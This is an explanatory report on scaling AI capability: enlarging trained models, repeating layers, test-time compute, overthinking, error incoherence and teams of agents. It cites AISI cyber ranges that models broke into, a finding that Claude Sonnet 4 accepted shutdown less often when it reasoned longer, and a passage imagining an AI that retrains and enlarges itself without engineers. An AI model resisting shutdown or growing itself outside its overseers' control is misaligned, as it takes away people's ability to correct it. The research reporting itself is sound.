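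A model can also run the same layers several times for each token. This design, called a looped transformer, adds successive steps of computation without adding parameters. According to press reports cited by draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture improved its unwritten reasoning, so developers may be able to increase the reasoning done per token by using a model's layers differently instead of adding more.

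## Can a trained model use capacity added afterwards?

Developers have added units and layers to trained language models, which is the closest anyone has come to giving an existing mind a larger brain. Models that are larger from the start usually do better, but their training doesn't involve fitting new parts to existing skills. Enlarging a trained model rarely improves it much right away. Most of the benefit comes after further training, and careless enlargement can ruin the model's performance until then.

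### Why new units are idle or disruptive at first

A new unit, like a new connection, does nothing if its outgoing strengths are zero and disturbs the network if they are random.

Suppose a small network has the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden units between the inputs and the output. A hidden unit passes on its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ = 4

h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ = 3

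output = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ = 8

If we add a third unit with random strengths, h₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ = 5, and an outgoing strength of −0.8, the output falls from 8 to 4. Training could repair this, but until it does, the larger network is worse than the smaller one.

Starting from zero is safer, but it can prevent the unit from learning. If every connection into and out of the unit is zero, changing any one of them doesn't affect the output, so training leaves them all at zero. If only the outgoing connections are zero, training can adjust those first and the incoming ones afterwards.

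### Growing a network without changing its answers

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, avoided both problems by copying units that already worked. In the example, the new unit h₃ would be an exact copy of h₂. To compensate, the outgoing strength of 2 would become 1 for each copy:

output = 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 8

The two copies respond identically to every input, so the larger network gives the same answers as the original. This is called function-preserving growth. The same method can make a network deeper by inserting layers that at first pass their input on unchanged.

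However, if the copies are identical, training gives them identical corrections, and the network has three hidden units but only the abilities of two. *Net2Net* solves this by adding a little noise to the copy. Another solution is to split the outgoing strength unevenly. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) shows that the copies' outgoing strengths only have to add up to the original, so a strength of 2 could be split into 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 1. In the simplest form of training, the second copy's incoming connections would then change three times as much as the first's, and the two units would become different.

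Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens tested their method on an image-recognition network. They trained a narrow version, with about 30 per cent of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to full size. The widened network learned faster than both a full-size network trained from scratch and a network widened with random units. It reached the same final accuracy as the one trained from scratch.

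*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) increases a language model's computation per token by doubling the number of parallel streams that process each token, from one to two, then four, then eight. Each new stream starts as a copy of an old one, and the model trains until it stops improving before the next doubling.

But keeping a model's answers unchanged during expansion isn't always best in the long run. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, doubled the width of parts of a language model halfway through its training. Adding units carelessly caused loss spikes, and plain copies tended to remain redundant. The researchers rescaled the connections to keep signals at their usual strength. When the number of inputs doubled and the new inputs were random, they multiplied the connection strengths by about 0.71, the same correction that May's criterion requires. They halved the strengths for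 copied inputs, because copied signals reinforce one another instead of partly cancelling. Models without this rescaling did better immediately after the expansion but worse by the end of training.

In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) reduced a small model's connections to 40 per cent of their strength, added new ones starting at zero and then added random noise to all of them. This disrupted the model, but the enlarged version regained the small model's performance within a few training steps and then learned faster than a model enlarged by the *Net2Net* method. Weakening the old connections probably makes it easier for the new units to contribute. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) also warns that added units can remain effectively unused.

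### Adding layers to a finished language model

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, enlarged Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They stacked two copies of it, keeping layers 1 to 24 of the first and layers 9 to 32 of the second, to make a model with 48 layers. Its performance dropped at first, probably because the second copy's layer 9 now received its input from layer 24 instead of layer 8. With further training, the model recovered quickly and then outperformed the original.

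*LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes a gentler method. The researchers added eight layers to Llama 2 7B, one after every four existing layers. Each new layer was a copy of the one before it with its output connections set to zero, so the enlarged model at first behaved exactly like the original. They then trained only the new layers on 80 billion tokens of computer code and mathematics, which took 16 graphics chips about a week.

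| Test | Mistral 7B | SOLAR 10.7B | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA Pro 8.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.8 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 64.2 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 83.3 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | – | – | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Average of all tests used | 61.0 | 66.0 | 39.6 | 44.2 |

The averages for the two pairs of models cover different tests, so they can't be compared with each other. Comparing SOLAR with Mistral doesn't separate the effect of the new layers from that of the extra training. In LLaMA Pro, the original parameters never changed, so the entire difference came from what the new layers learned.

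But Llama 2 7B could also have learned to program without getting larger. Code Llama 7B is the same model trained on another 500 billion tokens, with no added parameters. It scored 33.5 on HumanEval, better than LLaMA Pro, but only 31.1 on MMLU, far below the original model. The added layers seem to have mainly helped the model learn a new skill without overwriting old ones.

Copying a layer can also put units in the wrong places, because the tenth unit in one layer may do a very different job from the tenth unit in the next. The copied layer may then send signals to the wrong inputs of the layer after it. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, matched similar units in neighbouring layers, then averaged the two layers to make a new one. They enlarged Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 48 and trained it on 1.5 billion tokens. Their method did better overall than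 copying layers or averaging them without matching.

### Running the same layers again

An owner can also make a trained model repeat some of its layers, as a looped transformer does. This can work without further training, so it is a good test of whether the model can immediately use more processing power.

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a model that reached first place on a public leaderboard in 2024. Ng made it by duplicating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any of their parameters. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng reports that duplicating a single layer did nothing and duplicating too many made the model worse. Ng thinks groups of layers form circuits that only work as a whole.

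Repeating layers at full strength usually does harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that a model's average score on 16 tasks fell from 55.6 to 37.9 per cent when it ran a block of layers six times instead of once. The layers after the block were trained on the output of one pass, and repeated passes moved the signal far from anything in that training.

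Making a smaller change on each pass reduces the problem. Suppose a block increases a signal by 20 per cent, from 10 to 12. A second full pass raises it to 14.4, which is too high for the next layer. If each pass makes only half the change, the signal goes from 10 to 11 and then to 12.1, close to the 12 that one full pass produces. The second half-step also starts from the output of the first, so it may refine the result.

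With half-steps, Chen, Li and colleagues ran different numbers of layers twice in a 28-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Layers run twice | Change in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 in the middle | +0.18 |
| 4 in the middle | +0.55 |
| 6 in the middle | −0.82 |
| 12 in the middle | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

The middle layers are probably the safest to repeat because the first layers turn words into an internal form and the last layers turn that form back into predictions, while the middle layers' inputs and outputs are more alike. Researchers have also found that models often still work when middle layers are removed or swapped.

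However, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, often got better results by duplicating only the attention part of a model's first layers. A hobbyist's test of a 4-billion-parameter model, described on Austin's Nerdy Things, found that repeating layer 21 raised a combined score by 12 per cent, but repeating layer 3 broke the model. Nobody seems to have a reliable rule for predicting which layers will help when repeated without trying each one.

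The best version of the method used by Chen, Li and colleagues blends the result of the small steps with that of the original single pass. Across 45 combinations of model and test, it raised the score by more than 0.3 points in 27 and made little difference in 12. The largest gain in a recent model was 2.6 points, on a set of difficult exam questions. With the settings fixed in advance, a 30-billion-parameter model became more accurate on all eight tests, but only by about half a point on average.

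These gains also have to justify the extra computation. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated a quarter of the layers in Qwen3-8B, which increased the computation per token by 25 per cent. Its score on competition mathematics problems rose from 76.0 to 76.6, which could easily be chance. The 14-billion-parameter model from the same family took about a third longer than the modified 8B model and scored 80.2.

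### Can training teach a model to use the extra passes?

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained pairs of identical models on the same text, but looped one model in each pair so that it ran some of its layers twice. On two sets of mathematics problems, the looped model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 48.3 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent for the unlooped model. At 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, looping made no significant difference.

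Much of the small model's trouble came from reasoning until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer. A rule that made it answer before the limit raised the ordinary model's score to about 54 per cent, more than the loop had. When both models used the rule, the looped one still led by 57.3 to 54.8, even when the ordinary model was allowed equal computation. Overly easy tests don't explain why the larger models failed to improve, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored much higher than the 4-billion-parameter one on harder problems.

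In one attempt, researchers took a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason and trained it on 50 million tokens to use a second pass. It scored 51.0 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for an otherwise identical model trained without the second pass, and further passes lowered the score again. This is the clearest case here of extra processing power harming a working model even after some retraining, although 50 million tokens is very little.

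Successful conversions have used far more text. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) reports gains in mathematics from training existing models to repeat their layers. Sukthanker and Cameron put that training at about 50 billion tokens for billion-parameter models. *Closing the Loop* (2026) found that repeating all the layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model didn't by itself refine its answers. After the researchers fed the original token back in at every pass and trained the model to use the passes, it beat the unmodified model on most tests, even when the latter had the same amount of further training.

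Even a model trained to loop from the start gains less from another pass than from new layers. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) rates repeated passes at 0.46 on a scale where 0 means useless and 1 means as useful as new layers. In smaller experiments, *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026) found that looping provided about a third of the benefit of new layers. When the number of passes varied during training, Kolokolov's best model could run twice as many as it had trained with and lose little accuracy. Models trained with a fixed number of passes made more errors the further they went beyond it.

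Growing a model during training can also prepare it for extra passes through its layers. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained models that started shallow and gained copies of their middle layers. These models relied more on their later layers than ordinary models did. Repeating four middle layers, without any training for repetition, as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task but rarely helped the ordinary models. More than two repetitions often made the results worse.

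### Is growing a model cheaper than starting again?

Growing a model can save substantial computation if the developer plans it from the beginning. Kapl and colleagues' grown models matched ordinary ones on most kinds of task with about 80 per cent of the training compute, and did better at reasoning. Yu and colleagues saved up to 35 per cent when they doubled a model's width. Part of the saving comes from the model being smaller early in training. A model that is half its final size for half of its training text needs about 25 per cent less computation.

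The saving is larger for someone who already has the small model. Yu and colleagues enlarged theirs after 100 billion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. The enlarged model did better than one trained at full size on all 200 billion. The owner of a small model like this would need only half as much full-size training as someone who started again.

This advantage has limits. Mallik and colleagues enlarged models by various factors, up to a final size of 1.2 billion parameters, and found that doubling was the most reliable. Beyond a certain factor, training from scratch worked just as well. The advantage was greatest below about 20 tokens per parameter and shrank as training continued. They cite a 2025 study by Liew and Kato in which growth helped less when the small model had already trained for a very long time. Since the first human-level AI will probably have been trained extensively,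 enlarging it may save less than these experiments suggest.

Enlarged models also need a lot of training in absolute terms. The model in *KITE* (2026) grew from 34 billion to 67 billion parameters after training on 168 billion tokens. It then trained on another 223 billion, more than half of its total.

Looping, or repeating a model's layers, saves more memory than computation. *Closing the Loop* found that an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters performed at least as well as a looped model that used the same computation per token, and cost less to train. Looping makes most sense when the owner has spare processors but too little memory for a larger model.

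### What would change if an AI could retrain itself?

A trained AI can use new hardware immediately to run faster, think for longer or run more copies. Repeating a few of its layers might add a point or two to its test scores, but new units and layers add almost nothing until they are trained. Adding neurons to an emulated brain, as Bostrom proposes, would probably involve a similar delay.

The delay needn't be long. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, or about six operations per parameter. Suppose an owner enlarges an AI from one trillion parameters to two trillion and trains it on two trillion tokens. That requires

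6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations,

which would take a week on a data centre that performed 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The old model could keep working on other machines in the meantime, and the owner could discard the new one if it turned out worse.

An AI that could retrain itself could decide where to add layers, notice loss spikes and test the result without waiting for engineers. It could try out enlargements on copies of itself, as Sotala proposed. It could also grow whenever it had more to learn, which Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens suggested in 2015 for systems that learn continually. Such a system could start with a small network and later transfer its knowledge to a larger one.

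An AI that retrained itself would still need computation. The week of training in the example is spent almost entirely on arithmetic, so thinking faster would shorten it only if the AI found a more efficient method. Doubling both the model and its training text again would take four times as long on the same machines, and processors used for training couldn't run copies of the AI at the same time. The AI would also need new material to learn from. This is probably easiest to get in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the AI's own attempts, so those abilities might be the first to benefit from a larger model.

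## Does more time to think help an AI or lead it astray?

More time to think usually helps an AI with hard problems, especially when it can check its work along the way. But each further gain tends to need far more computation than the last. On some questions the extra time doesn't help, and on a few it makes the answers worse.

### How a fixed model uses more computation

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as improving a model's performance with additional computation while its parameters stay frozen. One way to do this is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Most language models do about the same amount of computation for every token, however difficult, but they can spread a difficult problem over many tokens. If a model multiplies two large numbers in writing, each line needs only a small calculation, and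 the finished lines stay in the text for later use. Written reasoning also lets the model notice a mistake and go back.

*s1* (2025) reports that a model scored 57 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition using about 7,320 tokens of reasoning per problem. The study's methods eventually stopped improving or ran out of context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

The owner can also have the model answer the same question several times. The attempts differ because models generate tokens partly at random. A program then picks one answer by a vote or with a checker. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this method, repeated sampling, the most common form of test-time scaling.

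Agents use the most computation. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, hundreds of times. When its record of the work gets too long for the context window, the model replaces the older parts with a summary, which may omit details that turn out to matter.

More thinking time can partly make up for a smaller model. A model with a tenth of the parameters can write about ten times as many tokens with the same computation. According to the 2026 survey, smaller models sometimes beat much larger ones given equal inference compute.

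### Why repeated attempts help when answers can be checked

Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of ten tries is correct is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and with 22 tries it is 90 per cent. If a proof checker can recognise the correct answer, the model will usually solve the problem even though most of its tries fail.

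Without a checker, the owner can't tell which of the ten answers is right. Voting helps only if the model already tends towards the right answer, because it removes random errors but makes consistent ones more likely. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 independent answers is right 75 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 25 per cent of the time.

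An imperfect checker also limits how much extra tries can help. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If 10 per cent of tries are correct, then out of every 100 the checker accepts 10 right answers and, on average, 4.5 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 69 per cent of the time. Extra tries make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't raise that percentage.

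Real attempts are not fully independent either. A model could average 10 per cent on a test by always solving one problem in ten and never solving the others, in which case ten tries would do no better than one. Most models fall between these extremes. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites research by Brown and colleagues in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 20 helped about as much as going from 100 to 200.

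### How far the gains go

The best recent measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

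The table shows the average gain when the budget is raised from the largest that other researchers typically use to the largest in this study. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column, calculated from those figures, puts the tests on the same scale.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain, in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
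| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

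The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the token budget grew by only 37 per cent, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and giving them 600 times as many made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens when they weren't told whether their answers were right. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains varied greatly from model to model. The two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

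Gains from more tokens continued longest in cybersecurity. The researchers also used results from 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models in that experiment were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8 per cent of the cyber tasks took the models more than 10 million tokens to solve.

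Extra time evidently helps most when a model is already good enough to use it. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model in the AISI study completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows the progress of older models such as GPT-4o levelling off early, while that of newer models rises steeply beyond a million tokens.

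A curve can also level off because the test has too few hard questions. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber tests with only 2.5 million tokens each. A larger token budget could therefore have raised their scores very little.

Repeated attempts help much more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. In ordinary use, nobody has the answer key, so the smaller figure is more realistic for questions of this kind. Feedback is easier to get in programming because the model can run its own code and see what happens.

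The best way to divide a budget also depends on the task. Making several separate attempts worked best on the medical and expert questions, where each attempt starts from the same text. It worked worst on tasks where an agent gradually changes files on a computer, presumably because each new attempt has to repeat the early work.

In late 2026, an AISI test showed how much an AI can achieve in a long run. The AI had to take control of the research department's systems in Zero Energy, a well-defended simulation of a company network that the institute built without deliberately leaving a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2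 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. No human defenders were trying to stop the models, and a mistake in the network's setup made the task easier. Still, the models kept a difficult project on course for many hours by designing experiments, combining the results and building their own tools.

The AISI curves count a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct, so extra tokens can raise the score but never lower it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the tests, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. To find out whether longer thinking does harm, researchers have to judge the model's final answer.

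### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they think. They tested nine models: three of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ 32B. In some experiments they asked for more or less reasoning. In others they let each model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to every question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

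The easiest task was to count two things. A model might be told that you have an apple and an orange, then given irrelevant statements about probability, and finally asked how many fruits you have. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent, and to about 80 per cent when the irrelevant material was computer code. Its reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distracting details, apparently in an attempt to use everything in the question.

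OpenAI's models were less affected by these distractions, but they made mistakes when a question's wording was familiar. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, a famous puzzle, but only asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. When the researchers asked for a set amount of reasoning, o3 did better after they added more irrelevant sentences, probably because these disguised the puzzle.

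More reasoning also led models astray when they had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted little. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely fixed this, because they could check their guesses against real data.

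The hardest task was a set of logic puzzles, such as working out which person has which job and lives in which house. When models chose their own length, the longer answers were less accurate. In the short answers, the models usually worked through the clues in order, while in the long ones they tested one possibility after another and kept questioning deductions they had already made. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, the results were mixed, and some models improved.

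The last failure concerned what models said about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the idea of being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers when it reasoned briefly, but in only 47 per cent when it reasoned at length. For o3 the figure rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it barely changed. Longer thinking can change a model's stated preferences, but not always in the same direction.

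These results show that extra thinking can do harm, but not how often it does, because the researchers designed the tasks to cause trouble. On four ordinary arithmetic tests, similar models stayed accurate with long reasoning. Accuracy also fell little with thinking time on the tasks where larger models had once done worse, so the harm from longer thinking seems to have a different cause from the harm from larger size. But the counting task resembles a common use of AI in one way, since people often give an AI long documents in which only a line or two matters.

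Another weakness of comparing short and long answers is that a model may keep writing because it is already confused, so the long answer could be a result of the confusion and not its cause. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is better evidence of real harm because it appeared both with and without that control.

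More often, overthinking is wasteful rather than harmful. Gema and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reasoning models used many more tokens than ordinary models on simple sums but were hardly any more accurate.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Some people worry that long thinking makes a mind erratic as well as inaccurate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times each and splitting their errors into two parts:

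error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its errors are entirely random.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is 13, so bias² is 9. The variance is 1, so the total error is 10 and the incoherence is 0.1. A better model might answer 9 and 13 equally often. Its average is 11, so bias² is 1, the variance is 4 and the total error is 5. This model has half the error but an incoherence of 0.8. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar formula for probabilities, and for programming, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

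The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, the models were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions are also harder, so they then split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still considerably more incoherent, though about as accurate.

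Yet when the researchers told models to reason for longer, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Length itself therefore probably doesn't cause erratic answers. A more natural explanation is that when models are uncertain, they write more and give different answers on different tries. If so, an unusually long answer is a useful warning that the model may be uncertain, but forbidding long answers wouldn't fix that uncertainty.

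Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models came closer to the minimum, but size reduced bias (consistent error) much faster than variance (random error), so the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

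As in the example with the answers 9 and 13, the random share of the errors can rise because consistent errors fall faster than random ones, so these results are not evidence that larger models are more disordered overall. In most of these experiments, large models made fewer errors of both kinds than small ones, but the errors that remained were harder to predict.

Random errors are also easier to correct. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, bias stayed the same but variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging ten removed 90 per cent of the variance.

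Hägele and colleagues reply that an agent in the real world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo a sent email or a deleted file. Small errors then build up. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left unrepaired is 90 per cent. Hägele and colleagues tested much older models than the best ones of late 2026. The successful runs on Zero Energy suggest that these newer models repair enough of their mistakes to work for many hours, at least when the computer shows them whether each step has worked.

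The study provides less evidence about an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal, the failure its title refers to. All of its tasks had clear targets, and the researchers believed the models' training hadn't rewarded anything very different from those targets. They acknowledge that a badly chosen training goal could produce consistent errors that come to dominate as inconsistent errors shrink.

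### Why thinking longer doesn't help a model see

Current models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy, many of which involve pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four similar ones. In one question, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if a model answered consistently across repeated tries and all four versions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

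Visual mistakes accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Reasoning in words probably can't recover a detail the model never picked up from the image. But the five best models got at least one answer right in every group, so some of their errors were random. A vote might correct those errors even where longer reasoning doesn't.

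A harder test, Humanity's Sixth Sense, gave a similar result. It asks about things that people take in at a glance, such as whether a car would fit through a gap. According to the Russian report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people scored 93.1 per cent and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. The test's makers attributed 94 per cent of the models' errors to perception and 5 per cent to logic. Giving the models more reasoning, about 4,000 tokens per answer on average, didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Letting them crop the image to look more closely made little difference.

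Voting wouldn't have helped with some of these questions either. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts. Elorian helped to create the test and presumably chose striking examples, but the models' errors here are clearly consistent. An owner could run these models for a week without getting the right answer. The models would need better vision, which means different training or a different design.

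### Have newer models learned when to stop?

Newer models solve several kinds of task with less effort. In the AISI study, later models used fewer tokens to solve tasks within their ability on four of six tests, covering cybersecurity, medicine and both kinds of software work, with no clear change in mathematics or on Humanity's Last Exam. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job in little more than a third of that time.

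The pattern is similar for questions about scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59 per cent, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. More intelligent models tended to use tools less.

A model can reach a good answer quickly without recognising that it is good enough. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, while on HealthBench they often replaced a good answer with a worse one. This is probably because a working program shows the model that it has finished, whereas a medical answer can always be rewritten. The HealthBench decline also came partly from the test instructions, which repeatedly invited the model to improve its answer or try something different, so a model free to stop might have done better.

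An owner can limit how long a model thinks rather than rely on the model's judgement. A token limit helped Sukthanker and Cameron's smallest model more than an extra pass through its layers did, and a program can stop a run once several attempts agree. It is still unclear whether models from late 2026 would make the mistakes that Gema and colleagues found in models from 2025.

Extra time helps most on long tasks with many steps that the AI can check. AISI compared the number of tokens that agents needed with the time a human expert would take on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions, so the number of tokens grows much faster than the human time. At the speed and price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a billion tokens would take about nine days and cost $2,300. If newer models follow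 the same pattern, an AI could finish a one-minute job almost at once but be slower than a person at a week's work. Faster hardware would help most with the longer projects.

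## Do more copies of an AI get more done?

More copies finish a job sooner if the work can be divided, but the part that can't be divided limits how much time they save. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work inspired in 1967, expresses this limit. If n copies share a fraction p of a job equally and one copy does the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose one copy needs 100 hours for a job, and 95 per cent of the work can be divided among copies. Ten copies need 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, so they are 6.9 times as fast. A thousand copies need about 5.1 hours, which is 19.6 times as fast. No number of copies can be more than 20 times as fast, because five hours of the work can't be divided. A faster mind has no such limit, since it also gets through those five hours sooner.

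The law leaves out the time that copies spend coordinating. If each copy added 36 seconds of coordination to the job, ten copies would take 14.6 hours and 100 would take about 7, but 1,000 would take 15.1, which is longer than ten would take.

Real teams of agents also use resources to coordinate. In the web-development tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so eight isn't necessarily the best size for other teams.

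### Kasparov against the crowd

In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another strong player advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Yudkowsky points out that the voters had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov. Their numbers did help, because the team played far better than its best members could have alone. But a chess player has to follow the consequences of a move in one mind, and the voters could share their thoughts only in words, so anyone who wanted to build on someone else's analysis first had to reconstruct it. A brilliant move would also lose the vote if most voters didn't understand it.

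The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions. AI copies would also have an advantage over the crowd, since every copy could be as skilled as the best player. Five thousand copies of Kasparov would have been a much stronger opponent. But they would tend to overlook the same moves, so they would still be less useful than one player who saw further ahead.

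### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each team the same tools and total step limit as a single agent, so each agent in a team had fewer steps.

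They tried four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a leader divided the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals without a leader, and the fourth added a leader to that discussion. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by single agents and by the first two kinds of team.

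| Task | One agent | Team with a leader | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 31.9 | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | about 56 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Tasks on a command line | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 17.0 |

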